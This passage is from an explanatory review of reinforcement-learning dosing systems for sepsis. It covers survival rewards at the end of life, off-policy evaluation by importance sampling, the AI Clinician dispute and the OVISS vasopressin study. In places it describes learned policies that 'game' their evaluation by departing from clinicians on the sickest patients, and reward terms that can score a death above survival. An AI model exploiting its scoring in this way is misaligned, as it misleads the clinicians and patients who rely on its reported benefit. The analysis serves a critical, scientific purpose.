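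Adding the current code status to the state would let the learner compare patients who had the same limit. This would reduce the confounding but leave the objective unchanged, so the learner would still look for the dose most likely to keep a comfort-care patient alive. Researchers could instead end each record when clinicians turn to comfort care, but they would then have to score the unfinished record. Counting it as a death brings back the original problem, while dropping it removes patients who were mostly doing badly. Estimating what would have happened with continued treatment requires similar patients who did continue, and there may be few of them.

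### Discharge to a hospice

Comfort care can also earn the full survival reward. If researchers count only deaths in hospital, a patient discharged to a hospice counts as a survivor. The man with cancer scores −100 if he dies on the unit and +100 if he moves to a hospice that afternoon, although he receives the same kind of care and dies the same evening.

Discharges to hospice are common. *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* examined 568 patients, with and without sepsis, who died in American hospitals or were discharged from them to hospice. Of these, 173 (30.5%) were discharged to hospice, where 59 died within a week and another 65 died later. A reward based on hospital deaths would count all 173 as successes. It would also favour hospitals that arrange hospice care quickly, regardless of the doses they gave beforehand.

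The AI Clinician's training avoided this problem by using deaths up to day 90, but its final test on eICU records did not. *medDreamer* similarly used 90-day mortality for sepsis but hospital mortality for a second task, choosing ventilator settings, which it learned from eICU.

MIMIC-IV also records deaths after discharge. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* reports hospital mortality of 11.6% for intensive-care stays and one-year mortality of 38.6%. When a dataset lacks deaths after discharge, researchers can count hospice discharges together with hospital deaths. *Epidemiology and outcomes of sepsis among hospitalizations with systemic lupus erythematosus* did this to avoid overestimating short-term survival. Combining the two makes mortality figures more comparable between hospitals, but a reward function based on the combined outcome would treat every hospice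 discharge as a failure, including those that patients had chosen.

### The AI Clinician at the bedside

Imperial College London handled treatment limits differently in its two planned clinical studies, by excluding patients who had them. The first study, XP1, excluded anyone "not for full active care", such as patients who were not to receive vasopressors, and anyone whom doctors expected to die within 24 hours. The college planned to enrol 15 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. The doctors on duty would not see the tool's recommendations in the first stage. In the second, the team would show the recommendations to clinicians to test whether the tool was acceptable and technically feasible, as the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* also describes.

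The XP1 registration estimates that the system could reduce mortality by a relative 10%, which would lower the 16.4% hospital mortality in the eICU records to 14.8%. This estimate is more plausible than the published policy value, which implies a fall to about 8% even if the discount is ignored.

XP2 (NCT05748301) admits adults in the first 24 hours of sepsis who are "for full escalation", meaning that no treatment limit applies. Doctors must also expect them to survive more than 24 hours. Each time they use the system, doctors would record whether the recommended dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether it would change the prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine gave it automatically. According to the copy of the registration on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2023), the team would also record technical failures, hourly SOFA scores for up to 48 hours, and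 deaths in intensive care and in hospital. XP2 could test whether the system works on a ward and whether doctors accept its doses. It could not test whether the system saves lives, because it has an estimated 64 participants and no comparison group.

Neither study has posted results on the registry. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023, and Imperial College London last updated its entry that February, when it listed the study as "not yet enrolling". By June 2026 the study's registry status was "unknown", which means that its planned end had passed and nobody had confirmed its status for two years. The trial-listing site Decentrialz also lists XP1's status as unknown. That study was due to end in August 2024, and its entry was last updated in October 2023. The studies may have taken place without a registry update, so these entries do not establish that the team abandoned them.

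An interview study, *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, gives some idea of how staff might respond. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) showed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals the AI Clinician's doses for one real patient. She was 45, on a breathing machine and dialysis, with a SOFA score of 15. Participants wanted reasons for the recommendations and tended to accept the recommendations that matched their own view. Several nurses objected to giving more fluid once her blood pressure had reached its target. The published case description doesn't include her wishes or any treatment limit, although staff would normally discuss these for someone this ill.

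### When the goal changes during treatment

A trial can solve the problem at its start by admitting only patients who are for full escalation, a judgement doctors make before they use the software. Every patient is then receiving treatment aimed at survival, so the system's objective matches the clinicians', and it will not recommend a vasopressor for someone who has already refused one. The restriction does not remove end-of-life patients from the training data, and their deaths have already influenced the recommended doses.

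It also narrows the group the results apply to. In the Singapore study, 19% of patients had a treatment limit at some point. Fewer would have had one in the first hours, when XP2 would enrol them, so many of these patients could enter a trial like XP2 and have a limit set later.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman enters XP2 with no limits on her treatment. Two days later her kidneys have failed, and her daughter says her mother would not want to live in a nursing home. The family and doctors agree not to start dialysis and to stop the vasopressor if she is no better by the weekend. Imperial College London set eligibility conditions for XP2, but its registration includes no procedure for such a change. The original AI Clinician has no variable for it either. Unless someone switches the software off, it will keep recommending the doses it estimates will maximise her chance of survival.

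The risk in XP2 is small because doctors still choose every dose and can ignore the recommendation. In routine use, staff would need a reliable way to suspend the system whenever a patient's goals changed. Suspending it would be enough for a patient who moves to comfort care, but not for this woman before the weekend, because she still wants treatment for a limited time and without dialysis, and a survival reward cannot represent those conditions.

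### A model of decisions to continue or withdraw

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, studied how intensive-care doctors decide whether to continue life support. Thirty-six doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals each judged 25 invented cases, choosing whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The cases varied in twelve respects, including age, frailty, the disabilities likely after intensive care, and whether the patient or family would probably find those disabilities acceptable.

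The team used the choices to fit a multinomial logistic regression. It gives each option a score *U*, which is a constant plus a weight for each feature of the case, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = e^*U*(option) / [e^*U*(continue) + e^*U*(trial) + e^*U*(withdraw)]

The score for withdrawal is fixed at zero. If the expected disabilities are most likely unacceptable to the patient, the score for continuing falls by 3.28 and the score for a trial by 1.94. Relative to withdrawal, the odds of continuing therefore fall by a factor of about 27, and the odds of a trial by a factor of about 7.

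The published weights can be applied to an invented patient. He is 70, is not improving, and has a frailty score of 3 or 4. Before admission, his life expectancy was more than five years. He will probably be left with mild heart failure, moderate lung impairment and some neurological disability. The other features are set to their mildest levels.

| Patient's view of the expected disabilities | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
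|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Doctors would thus be about six times as likely to withdraw treatment from the second patient, although the two have the same illness and outlook. If the first patient were 85, the probability of withdrawal would rise only to 29%. Over the whole range from 40 to 85, age had the largest influence of any feature, followed by patient and family values. Expected length of stay had no clear effect.

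These percentages describe broad tendencies, since the model explains only part of the variation in doctors' choices. It gave the option a doctor chose a typical probability of 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The cases did not name a disease. Four members of the team own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

Thoral and colleagues note that existing intensive-care databases do not contain the factors that doctors use for these decisions. This limits what developers of dosing systems can do with past records, because even a complete history of code status would show when the goal changed but not what the patient would have accepted. The model also captures a single moment, whereas doctors reassess a patient repeatedly as the illness develops and after each meeting with the family.

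The software shows a doctor what percentage of colleagues would make each choice. It does not estimate what the patient would choose, and Thoral et al. warn that it could reinforce majority opinion among doctors. In similar experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, so the team recommends testing the model with the public and with patient organisations.

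## How policies are scored without treating anyone

The AI Clinician's estimated benefit comes from weighted importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. The method gives the right answer with unlimited data and no hidden confounding, but with sepsis records, a handful of patients can determine the result.

### Weighted importance sampling

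Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability that clinicians give treatment *a* in state *s*, and π(*s*, *a*) the probability that the new policy does. Under the clinicians' policy, the probability of a whole stay *H* is

*P*_μ(*H*) = *p*(*s*₁) × μ(*s*₁, *a*₁) × *T*(*s*₂, *s*₁, *a*₁) × μ(*s*₂, *a*₂) × …

Here *p*(*s*₁) is the chance that a patient starts in the first state, and *T* is the chance of moving from one state to the next after a given treatment. Under the new policy, π replaces μ, but the patients and the disease stay the same. Dividing the second probability by the first therefore cancels everything except the treatment choices:

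ρ(*H*) = *P*_π(*H*) / *P*_μ(*H*) = ∏ₜ π(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) / μ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A patient's weight is the probability that the policy would choose the treatments the patient received, divided by the probability that clinicians would. If the policy always recommends what a patient received in two successive steps, and clinicians give that treatment half the time at each step, the weight is (1 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.5) = 4. The patient represents others in the same states whom clinicians treated differently. If the policy would never have given one of the treatments, the weight is zero.

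Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each patient's return *G* (the discounted total of the rewards) by the weight and averages over all *N* patients:

*V*(π) ≈ (1 / *N*) Σᵢ ρᵢ*G*ᵢ

This is correct on average because each stay occurs with probability *P*_μ in the records, and multiplying by *P*_π / *P*_μ leaves *P*_π, its probability under the new policy. In a small sample, however, one large weight can push the estimate far beyond 100, the highest possible return. The weighted version prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

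*V*(π) ≈ Σᵢ ρᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ

The weights average 1 in the long run, so the two versions give nearly the same estimate when there is enough data. In small samples, dividing by the sum of the weights biases the estimate. With a single patient, for example, the weight cancels, so every policy that gives the patient any weight gets the same score as the patient.

In the following invented example, three of five patients survived, including the two whose treatment was closest to the policy's. The example ignores discounting.

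| Patient | Return | Weight | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | +100 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | +100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | −100 | 0.1 | −10 |
| 5 | −100 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Sum | 100 | 5.21 | 499 |

The plain mean is 100 / 5 = 20, which corresponds to 60% survival. The weighted estimate is 499 / 5.21, or about 96, which corresponds to 98% survival. The first patient accounts for 77% of the weight. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been −58.

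The effective sample size expresses how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

(Σρ)² / Σρ² = 5.21² / 17.02 ≈ 1.6

Researchers sometimes cap large weights to reduce this dependence. In this example, a cap of 1 lowers the estimate to 90 and raises the effective sample size to 2.4. Researchers may also use bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the same patients, with repeats, to see how much the estimate varies. About 86% of such samples would score above 80 here, because the same two survivors keep appearing in them. Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, also used bootstrapping and acknowledged that the resulting confidence interval may be biased.

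### How few patients count

The longer a patient's stay, the less likely clinicians are to have chosen the policy's recommended treatment at every step. If they choose it half the time, the chance of a complete match is 1 in 16 for a patient with four steps and 1 in 8,192 for a patient with 13.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how many patients drop out of the score, using 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They learned a policy with 750 states and a survival reward, then tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole dataset. Even for a policy that always picked the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

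The team repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data. Unweighted estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude. Weighted estimates were plausible but varied too much for the team to say firmly which policy was best. The learned policy did better under one weighted method, but that method relied partly on a model of the illness that was too optimistic. Used alone, the model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although with the team's discount factor of 0.95 and stays of 13 steps, saving every patient would be worth only about 51. With a weighted method that used no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone appeared to be best.

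Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, co-wrote the paper. It appeared in May 2018, several months before the AI Clinician.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a similar MIMIC-III dataset. They compared learned policies with deliberately crude ones and with a neural network trained only to imitate clinicians. With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital, weighted importance sampling gave these results:

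| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 61.54 |
| Never treat | 84.29 |
| Pick any of the 25 treatments at random | 86.80 |
| Imitate clinicians | 86.66 |
| Best learned policy | 89.37 |
| Always give the maximum of both drugs | −89.05 |

A network that only copied clinicians scored 25 points higher than they did, which should not happen. The best learned policy scored 2.7 points higher than the copy, less than the standard deviation between its own training runs (2.95). Nearly all of its apparent advantage over clinicians therefore came from something other than learning better treatment.

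The score of 84.29 equals 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the return of a patient who survived after exactly 18 steps. Two of the four learned policies got this score, as did a policy that switched at random between no drugs and the maximum. The error must have come from placing virtually all the weight on survivors with 18-step stays. Short stays match more often, but a long stay that does match gets a much larger weight because every matching step multiplies the weight. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment half the time, a match over four steps has a weight of 16, and one over 18 steps has a weight of 262,144.

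The lower quartile of the AI Clinician's published value is also 84.3 to one decimal place. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if survivors with full 72-hour records had most of the weight there too.

When so few patients count toward a score, changing the test group can reverse a result. Luo and colleagues grouped patients by how quickly and how steadily an early-warning score changed. In two groups whose early-warning scores were falling at a similar rate, clinicians' treatment scored 67 and 69, but random treatment scored −94 in the steadier group and 89 in the other.

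The choice of estimator matters as much. A doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with predicted action values and should remain accurate if either part is right. In this study it gave every policy a value between −0.95 and −0.35, which would mean that about half the patients die under every policy. It also ranked maximum doses above no treatment, the reverse of the order in the table. Luo and colleagues attributed such failures to errors in both parts. Their predictions of clinicians' behaviour were worst for rare treatments, which produce the largest weights. If clinicians give a treatment 2% of the time and the model estimates 1%, the weight doubles, and a second such error doubles it again. Adjusting the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies made some of the largest weights even larger.

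The study used only simple linear models for its learned policies, so more powerful models might have done better. But the scoring method also failed on policies that involved no learning, which means better models would not fix it.

The records may contain little information about dosing. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* tested whether including the treatment improved a model's predictions of how a sepsis patient's severity would change. In preliminary results it made no significant difference, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety in clinicians' treatment decisions. If so, a large estimated gain from better doses is more likely to be an artifact of the evaluation than a real benefit.

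### The dispute over giving no drugs

Jeter and colleagues saw the no-drug policy's high score in the AI Clinician's results as a sign that the evaluation was faulty. They also argued that, under importance sampling, the AI could "game the system" by departing from clinicians' practice in the most difficult patients. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but hardly counts against a policy that would have given different doses, because that patient's weight in the estimate is close to zero.

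Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate discards everyone who received any drug, so it "only evaluates the healthiest patients" and cannot be compared with the estimates for the AI and clinicians' policies. They said the AI policy did not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They added that the clinicians' policy is closer to giving no drugs than the AI policy is, yet has the lowest value of the three.

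The explanation of the no-drug score is right, and Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect in their own data. But it also means that the method can rank a bad policy above clinicians simply by selecting healthier patients. The developers used the same method to score the AI policy.

When researchers score clinicians on their own records, every patient counts equally, so no selection takes place, however little treatment the clinicians gave. Comparing the AI policy with the clinicians' policy therefore cannot rule out that selection affected the AI policy's score. The AI policy's tendency to recommend vasopressors shows that its score did not come mainly from untreated patients, but it does not show that the most heavily weighted patients were representative. They could have been patients who received a low dose of vasopressor and were recovering anyway.

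Jeter and colleagues overstated their case by describing importance weights as part of the AI Clinician's training. Its developers used the weights only after training, to choose one of the 500 models and test it. Choosing the highest-scoring model may well favour one that happens to avoid hard cases, but training did not reward models for avoiding them.

In Jeter and colleagues' own version of the system, all the patients had received both drugs and 40% had died. The clinicians' policy scored about 15 to 20 and the best AI policy about 40, which Jeter and colleagues equated with a mortality of roughly 30%. The apparent gain remained even without untreated patients to inflate the score. But this system also left a patient without treatment during hours of low blood pressure, so a high score did not guarantee sensible doses.

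Neither the critique nor the reply shows how many patients accounted for most of the weight in the AI policy's score, how ill they were or how long they stayed. Reporting these figures could narrow the dispute.

### Mortality and the gap between doses

Some researchers avoid importance sampling and plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree. This seems to imply that patients do best when clinicians happen to follow the policy.

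In the following invented example, two useless policies pass this test. One never gives fluid, and the other always gives 50 ml.

| Patients | Fluid given | Mortality | Gap from never treating | Gap from always giving 50 ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 ml | 5% | 100 ml | 50 ml |
| Moderately ill | 500 ml | 15% | 500 ml | 450 ml |
| Severely ill | 2,000 ml | 40% | 2,000 ml | 1,950 ml |

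For both policies, mortality is lowest where the gap is smallest, but only because mildly ill patients receive little fluid and seldom die. The table would look the same whether fluid had no effect or saved some of the severely ill patients. Treating the plot as evidence for the policy therefore repeats the error of confounding by indication.

Gottesman and colleagues showed this with real data. They plotted the results for their learned policy, random treatment and no treatment, and found similar curves. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three apart. The usual dose levels contribute to the problem. In Luo and colleagues' data, the median doses in the first three nonzero fluid levels were 40, 94 and 315 ml per step, compared with 950 ml in the highest. On a scale wide enough for the largest doses, most recommendations are close to zero, so the gap between the recommended and given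 doses is roughly the dose the patient received.

The other arm of the U, which contains patients who received less than the policy recommended, can rise for a similar reason. If a policy reserves its highest doses for the sickest patients, those given far less than it recommends will mostly be very sick, and many will die whatever the dose.

The AI Clinician's plot also used each patient's average gap between the doses given and recommended, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged this flaw, and their reply included a new plot in which excesses and shortfalls added up instead of cancelling. The new plot is still confounded, because sicker patients tend to receive larger doses over more steps and so can accumulate a larger total gap.

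*Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, a 2022 editorial, still uses this argument. It reports that, for one fluid-dosing system, mortality was lowest in patients who received close to the estimated volume. It cautions that the system is of limited use without prospective studies, but does not mention that the same result could occur if those patients were healthier to begin with.

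### Testing a policy on other hospitals' records

Testing a policy on records from other hospitals helps detect whether the learner has exploited lucky results of rare treatments, because the same luck is unlikely to recur elsewhere. It does not detect confounding by indication, which will appear in the new records too, so a policy with this error will seem to have passed an independent test.

A policy's score can also differ between hospitals even when the policy works equally well in each. The weights depend on local clinicians' habits, so researchers have to estimate μ again for each hospital. The more closely a policy resembles local practice, the more patients will have received treatment that matches it.

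Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the AI Clinician's dose-gap plots differed between the two databases. In the Boston records, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality of those whose dose matched. In the eICU Research Institute records, the same shortfall was not associated with higher mortality. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston plot was noisier because its test set was far smaller (3,417 patients against about 80,000), and that a policy normally performs better on data from its own hospital. They also cited a feasibility trial whose results tended to favour giving less fluid.

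If noise explains the difference, the larger database should be more reliable, and its plot gives no reason to think that patients needed the extra fluid the AI policy recommended. Both plots are confounded, so neither measures the effect of fluid. The difference may mean only that the link between dose and severity varies between hospitals.

The two datasets were also built somewhat differently. In the Boston records, the team set the 72-hour window around each patient's onset of sepsis. In the larger database, they used the first 72 hours of intensive care and included only patients whose sepsis had begun within 36 hours of admission. They also had to interpret more than 10,000 different text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. They sensibly excluded hospitals with poor dose records, but the results therefore don't show how the policy would perform there.

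Nguyen and colleagues add that results may not hold as medical practice changes, even within one hospital. They recommend treating most such outputs as hypotheses to test rather than as prescriptions.

A simulator allows a more direct check, because researchers can run the policy in it and compare the results with the estimate. *EpiCare* (2024) provides simulated courses of care for testing five learning methods and five evaluation methods. This kind of check can expose a bad estimate, as it did in Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator, but a method that works on simulated patients may still fail on hospital records with hidden confounding.

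### Scoring a policy under several rewards

Researchers normally score a policy with the same reward they used to train it. If they chose an arbitrary balance between survival and short-term measurements, the policy may look good only under that balance. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by scoring each policy under reward functions other than its own.

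Their policies set two controls on a ventilator for patients with severe Covid-19: the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, and the proportion of oxygen in the air. The team used 1,118 admissions from Dutch intensive-care units, with an average length of 12.8 days and a decision every hour. The reward had two parts:

*R* = *w* × (short-term reward) + (final reward)

The short-term part depended on oxygen levels and how well the lungs removed carbon dioxide. The final part covered death, length of stay and whether the patient went home. The team trained models with *w* set to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8, then scored each promising policy under the five values it had not been trained on.

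The team trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each. One always chose the treatment with the highest action value, while the other could move each ventilator setting by only one level at a time, to prevent abrupt changes. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well under their own reward. When the team changed the weighting, 9,635 of these still performed well, and the other 44% proved suboptimal.

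So nearly half of the apparently good policies depended on one particular balance between short-term and final results. The remaining 56% passed a useful but limited test. With so many candidates and only about 335 admissions in the test set, some would have looked good by chance, and changing the reward still tests them on the same patients. One model scored excellently under every weighting but was biased against a specific combination of high pressure and high oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues found this bias only by inspecting the model's action values, and thought it might rule the model out for clinical use.

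All six versions also contained the same terms, so a mistake in any term would affect every version. The supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, contains a possible mistake. For patients with poor oxygen levels, the printed formula deducts a point when the oxygen measure rises by more than 20% and adds one when it falls by that much. The signs may be correct if the team subtracted the later value from the earlier one. If they are reversed, rescoring with a different *w* would not reveal it.

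Luo and colleagues made larger changes, using three separate rewards: survival alone, survival with SOFA and lactate, and an early-warning score. The best-performing method depended on the reward, but some failures occurred under all three. For example, a policy that ignored the patient and drew treatments at random, in proportion to how often clinicians had used them, scored higher than the clinicians under every reward. More frequent rewards did not stop a few patients from dominating the estimate.

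*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* found that a policy's effectiveness and its safety during treatment do not necessarily improve together. Researchers who report one combined score can miss a policy that gains effectiveness by giving up some safety.

### What a survival score cannot test

Even a perfect estimate would answer only the question that the reward poses. Suppose researchers knew exactly what two policies would achieve in 100 patients:

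| | Survivors | Survivors who can live independently | Survival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 84 | 42 | 68 |
| Policy B | 82 | 62 | 64 |

Policy A scores higher on survival, 68 to 64, although 20 more patients would live independently under policy B. Some patients would choose A and others B. The score favours A because the reward gives independence no value. More data, better weights or a second hospital would only make the researchers more certain of the two scores. The score cannot show that survival was the wrong goal, or an incomplete one, because it is based only on survival.

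Measures of how closely a policy imitates clinicians can also miss harmful imitation. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that a standard error measure failed to detect policies that had copied the withdrawal of vasopressors at the end of life.

To check whether the goal is right, researchers need information that the reward leaves out, such as survivors' later health or what patients say they would accept. They could then rescore the policies, as Roggeveen and colleagues did, but with an outcome missing from the original reward. Someone still has to decide which outcomes to include. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that healthcare, unlike a game, has no natural reward signal, so researchers should validate the reward itself and publish that work as a contribution in its own right.

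## Whether the policies recommend more aggressive care

The claim that a survival reward leads to aggressive care can mean that a policy recommends more of a drug than clinicians give, more than improves survival, or more than the patient wants. Researchers can compare the policy's doses with the clinicians' directly from the records. To tell whether the extra treatment saves lives, they need evidence of its effect, preferably from a randomised trial. Hospital databases rarely record whether patients would want it. Most published evidence compares doses, and the results differ from one system to another.

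### Doses compared with those of clinicians

In the AI Clinician's final test, clinicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy recommended them 30% of the time. When clinicians' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than the policy recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min, a substantial dose. The policy also recommended less fluid on average than clinicians gave.

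Recommending more vasopressor and less fluid changes the balance of treatments, so calling it more aggressive overall would be misleading. Peake and colleagues tested a similar shift in their randomised trial and found no difference in days alive and out of hospital. Clinicians' doses are also an imperfect standard. Critical Care Reviews' *65 trial*, a summary of a trial that reduced vasopressor exposure in older patients, notes that clinicians routinely kept blood pressure above the recommended target. A policy that recommends less vasopressor than clinicians gave may therefore still recommend enough.

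A system that aims only at survival can still recommend much the same treatment as clinicians. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that finds similar past patients, estimates hospital mortality under twelve treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest estimate. In 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients, its recommendations matched the clinicians' choices 90.5% of the time for vasopressors and 67.6% of the time for fluids and diuretics. The system chooses treatment one four-hour step at a time, whereas the AI Clinician plans over the whole record. Comparing each patient with similar past patients may also keep its recommendations close to ordinary practice.

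The same study shows that doctors often depart from a system's recommendations. The team gave 228 American critical-care physicians descriptions of complex sepsis cases, some with a recommended treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for those without advice. Those with advice were about as likely to move towards a poor recommendation as towards a good one, but they often adjusted a poor one to a neighbouring dose. As a result, 56.3% of their decisions were ones an expert panel had rated optimal, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the system. The rate for physicians without advice was 47.1%, which was not significantly different from 56.3%.

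### The OVISS study of vasopressin

The largest reported increase in treatment comes from OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), the 2025 study by Kalimouttou and colleagues. Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism from norepinephrine. Clinicians usually add it when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough, but guidelines give no firm threshold for doing so.

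The team trained their system on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, all with septic shock and already receiving norepinephrine. They tested it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere: 3,056 in MIMIC-IV, 910 in eICU and 6,251 in a Pennsylvania hospital system. For each hour of a patient's record, up to 120 hours, the system chose only whether to start vasopressin, not the dose or when to stop.

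The table below shows how its rule differed from clinicians' practice in the 10,217 outside patients. The last four rows give medians at the time the drug was started.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate, mmol per litre | 3.6 | 2.5 |

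The medians describe different groups of patients. The rule's figures include thousands of patients whose clinicians never gave them vasopressin, many of them probably less ill, so the table does not show how much earlier the same patient would have received the drug under the rule. Practice also varied between hospitals. Clinicians started vasopressin in 47% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 20% of the eICU patients, while the rule recommended it for 87% and 89%, or 1.8 and 4.5 times as many.

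#### The reward

OVISS did not use a mortality-only reward. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website for intensive-care doctors, lists the terms:

- −20 for death
- +1 for each hour survived
- +1 if lactate fell over the next six hours
- +1 if mean blood pressure rose from below 65 to at least 65 within four hours
- +3 if the SOFA score fell over the next six hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours

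As the review points out, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets 24 points for survival, and one who dies there after 44 hours gets 44 − 20 = 24. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who died scores slightly higher, about 23 points to 21, because the penalty comes late. The other reward terms can widen the gap. *ABC’S of AI*, which uses OVISS as its worked example, warns that small rewards of this kind can add up to more than the penalty for death.

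The norepinephrine term in the reward also favours vasopressin. Earlier trials had shown that vasopressin lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine, so starting it tends to add a point to the reward whether or not the patient benefits. It may add three more through the SOFA score, which in its standard form counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. These terms may explain some of the increase from 31% to 87%, so OVISS is weak evidence that a survival reward leads to more treatment.

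#### The mortality result

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which clinicians acted as the rule recommended with hours in which they did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment were roughly half as high (0.47), and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same (1.00).

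The association depended on how the team set up the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 gave an odds ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11), and adding hospital and unit characteristics in the Pennsylvania data gave 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). The team called this last result consistent with the main one. All the estimates point towards benefit, but several are also compatible with no effect.

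Equal weights make death count for less, so that test cannot show what a policy trained mainly for survival would recommend. *ABC’S of AI* proposes the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards combined can never outweigh the penalty for death.

The study's E-value was 1.46, so a fairly weak unmeasured confounder could explain the whole association. The calculation approximates the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, as is common when deaths are frequent, and puts its inverse, 1.11, into the E-value formula. The same calculation gives only 1.27 for the confidence limit nearest to no effect, an odds ratio of 0.91. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon clinicians controlled it, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

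As one negative control, the team checked whether agreement with the rule was associated with dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no significant association. But severe illness raises the risk of death in odd and even hours alike, so this test would be unlikely to detect confounding by severity.

The team compared the learned rule with three simple alternatives, such as starting vasopressin once lactate exceeds 4 or norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three did worse than clinicians. *ABC'S of AI* says these thresholds would start treatment too late to be clinically relevant and suggests lactate above 2 or norepinephrine above 0.25. If a threshold like that did as well as the learned rule, hospitals would not need the software. The Bottom Line adds that the learning method could choose treatments that clinicians had never tried in a given state without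 being penalized. Its reviewer still supported a trial in which a human checks each decision.

OVISS had no data on survivors' mental or physical function, so if the rule did keep more patients alive, the study could not show what condition they were in.

### A randomised test of earlier vasopressin

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, but she concluded that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier. An observational study cannot establish that, but a randomised trial can test it.

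*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, VASSPR, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each month, every hospital switched between starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it at 0.4 µg/kg/min. The order was random, and doctors could depart from the strategy for individual patients. The main outcome was death within 28 days. In October 2026, Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported that the Intermountain Health researchers found that giving the drug earlier did not improve survival.

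The two thresholds lie on either side of the medians in OVISS, 0.20 for the rule and 0.37 for clinicians, so the trial provides direct evidence on whether earlier is better. It does not test the learned rule, which also uses lactate, SOFA and time since the onset of shock. The trial may also have missed a small benefit. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Earlier trials of vasopressin and related drugs, pooled in a meta-analysis that *ABC’S of AI* cites, gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). On this evidence, a large survival benefit from giving most patients vasopressin early is unlikely.

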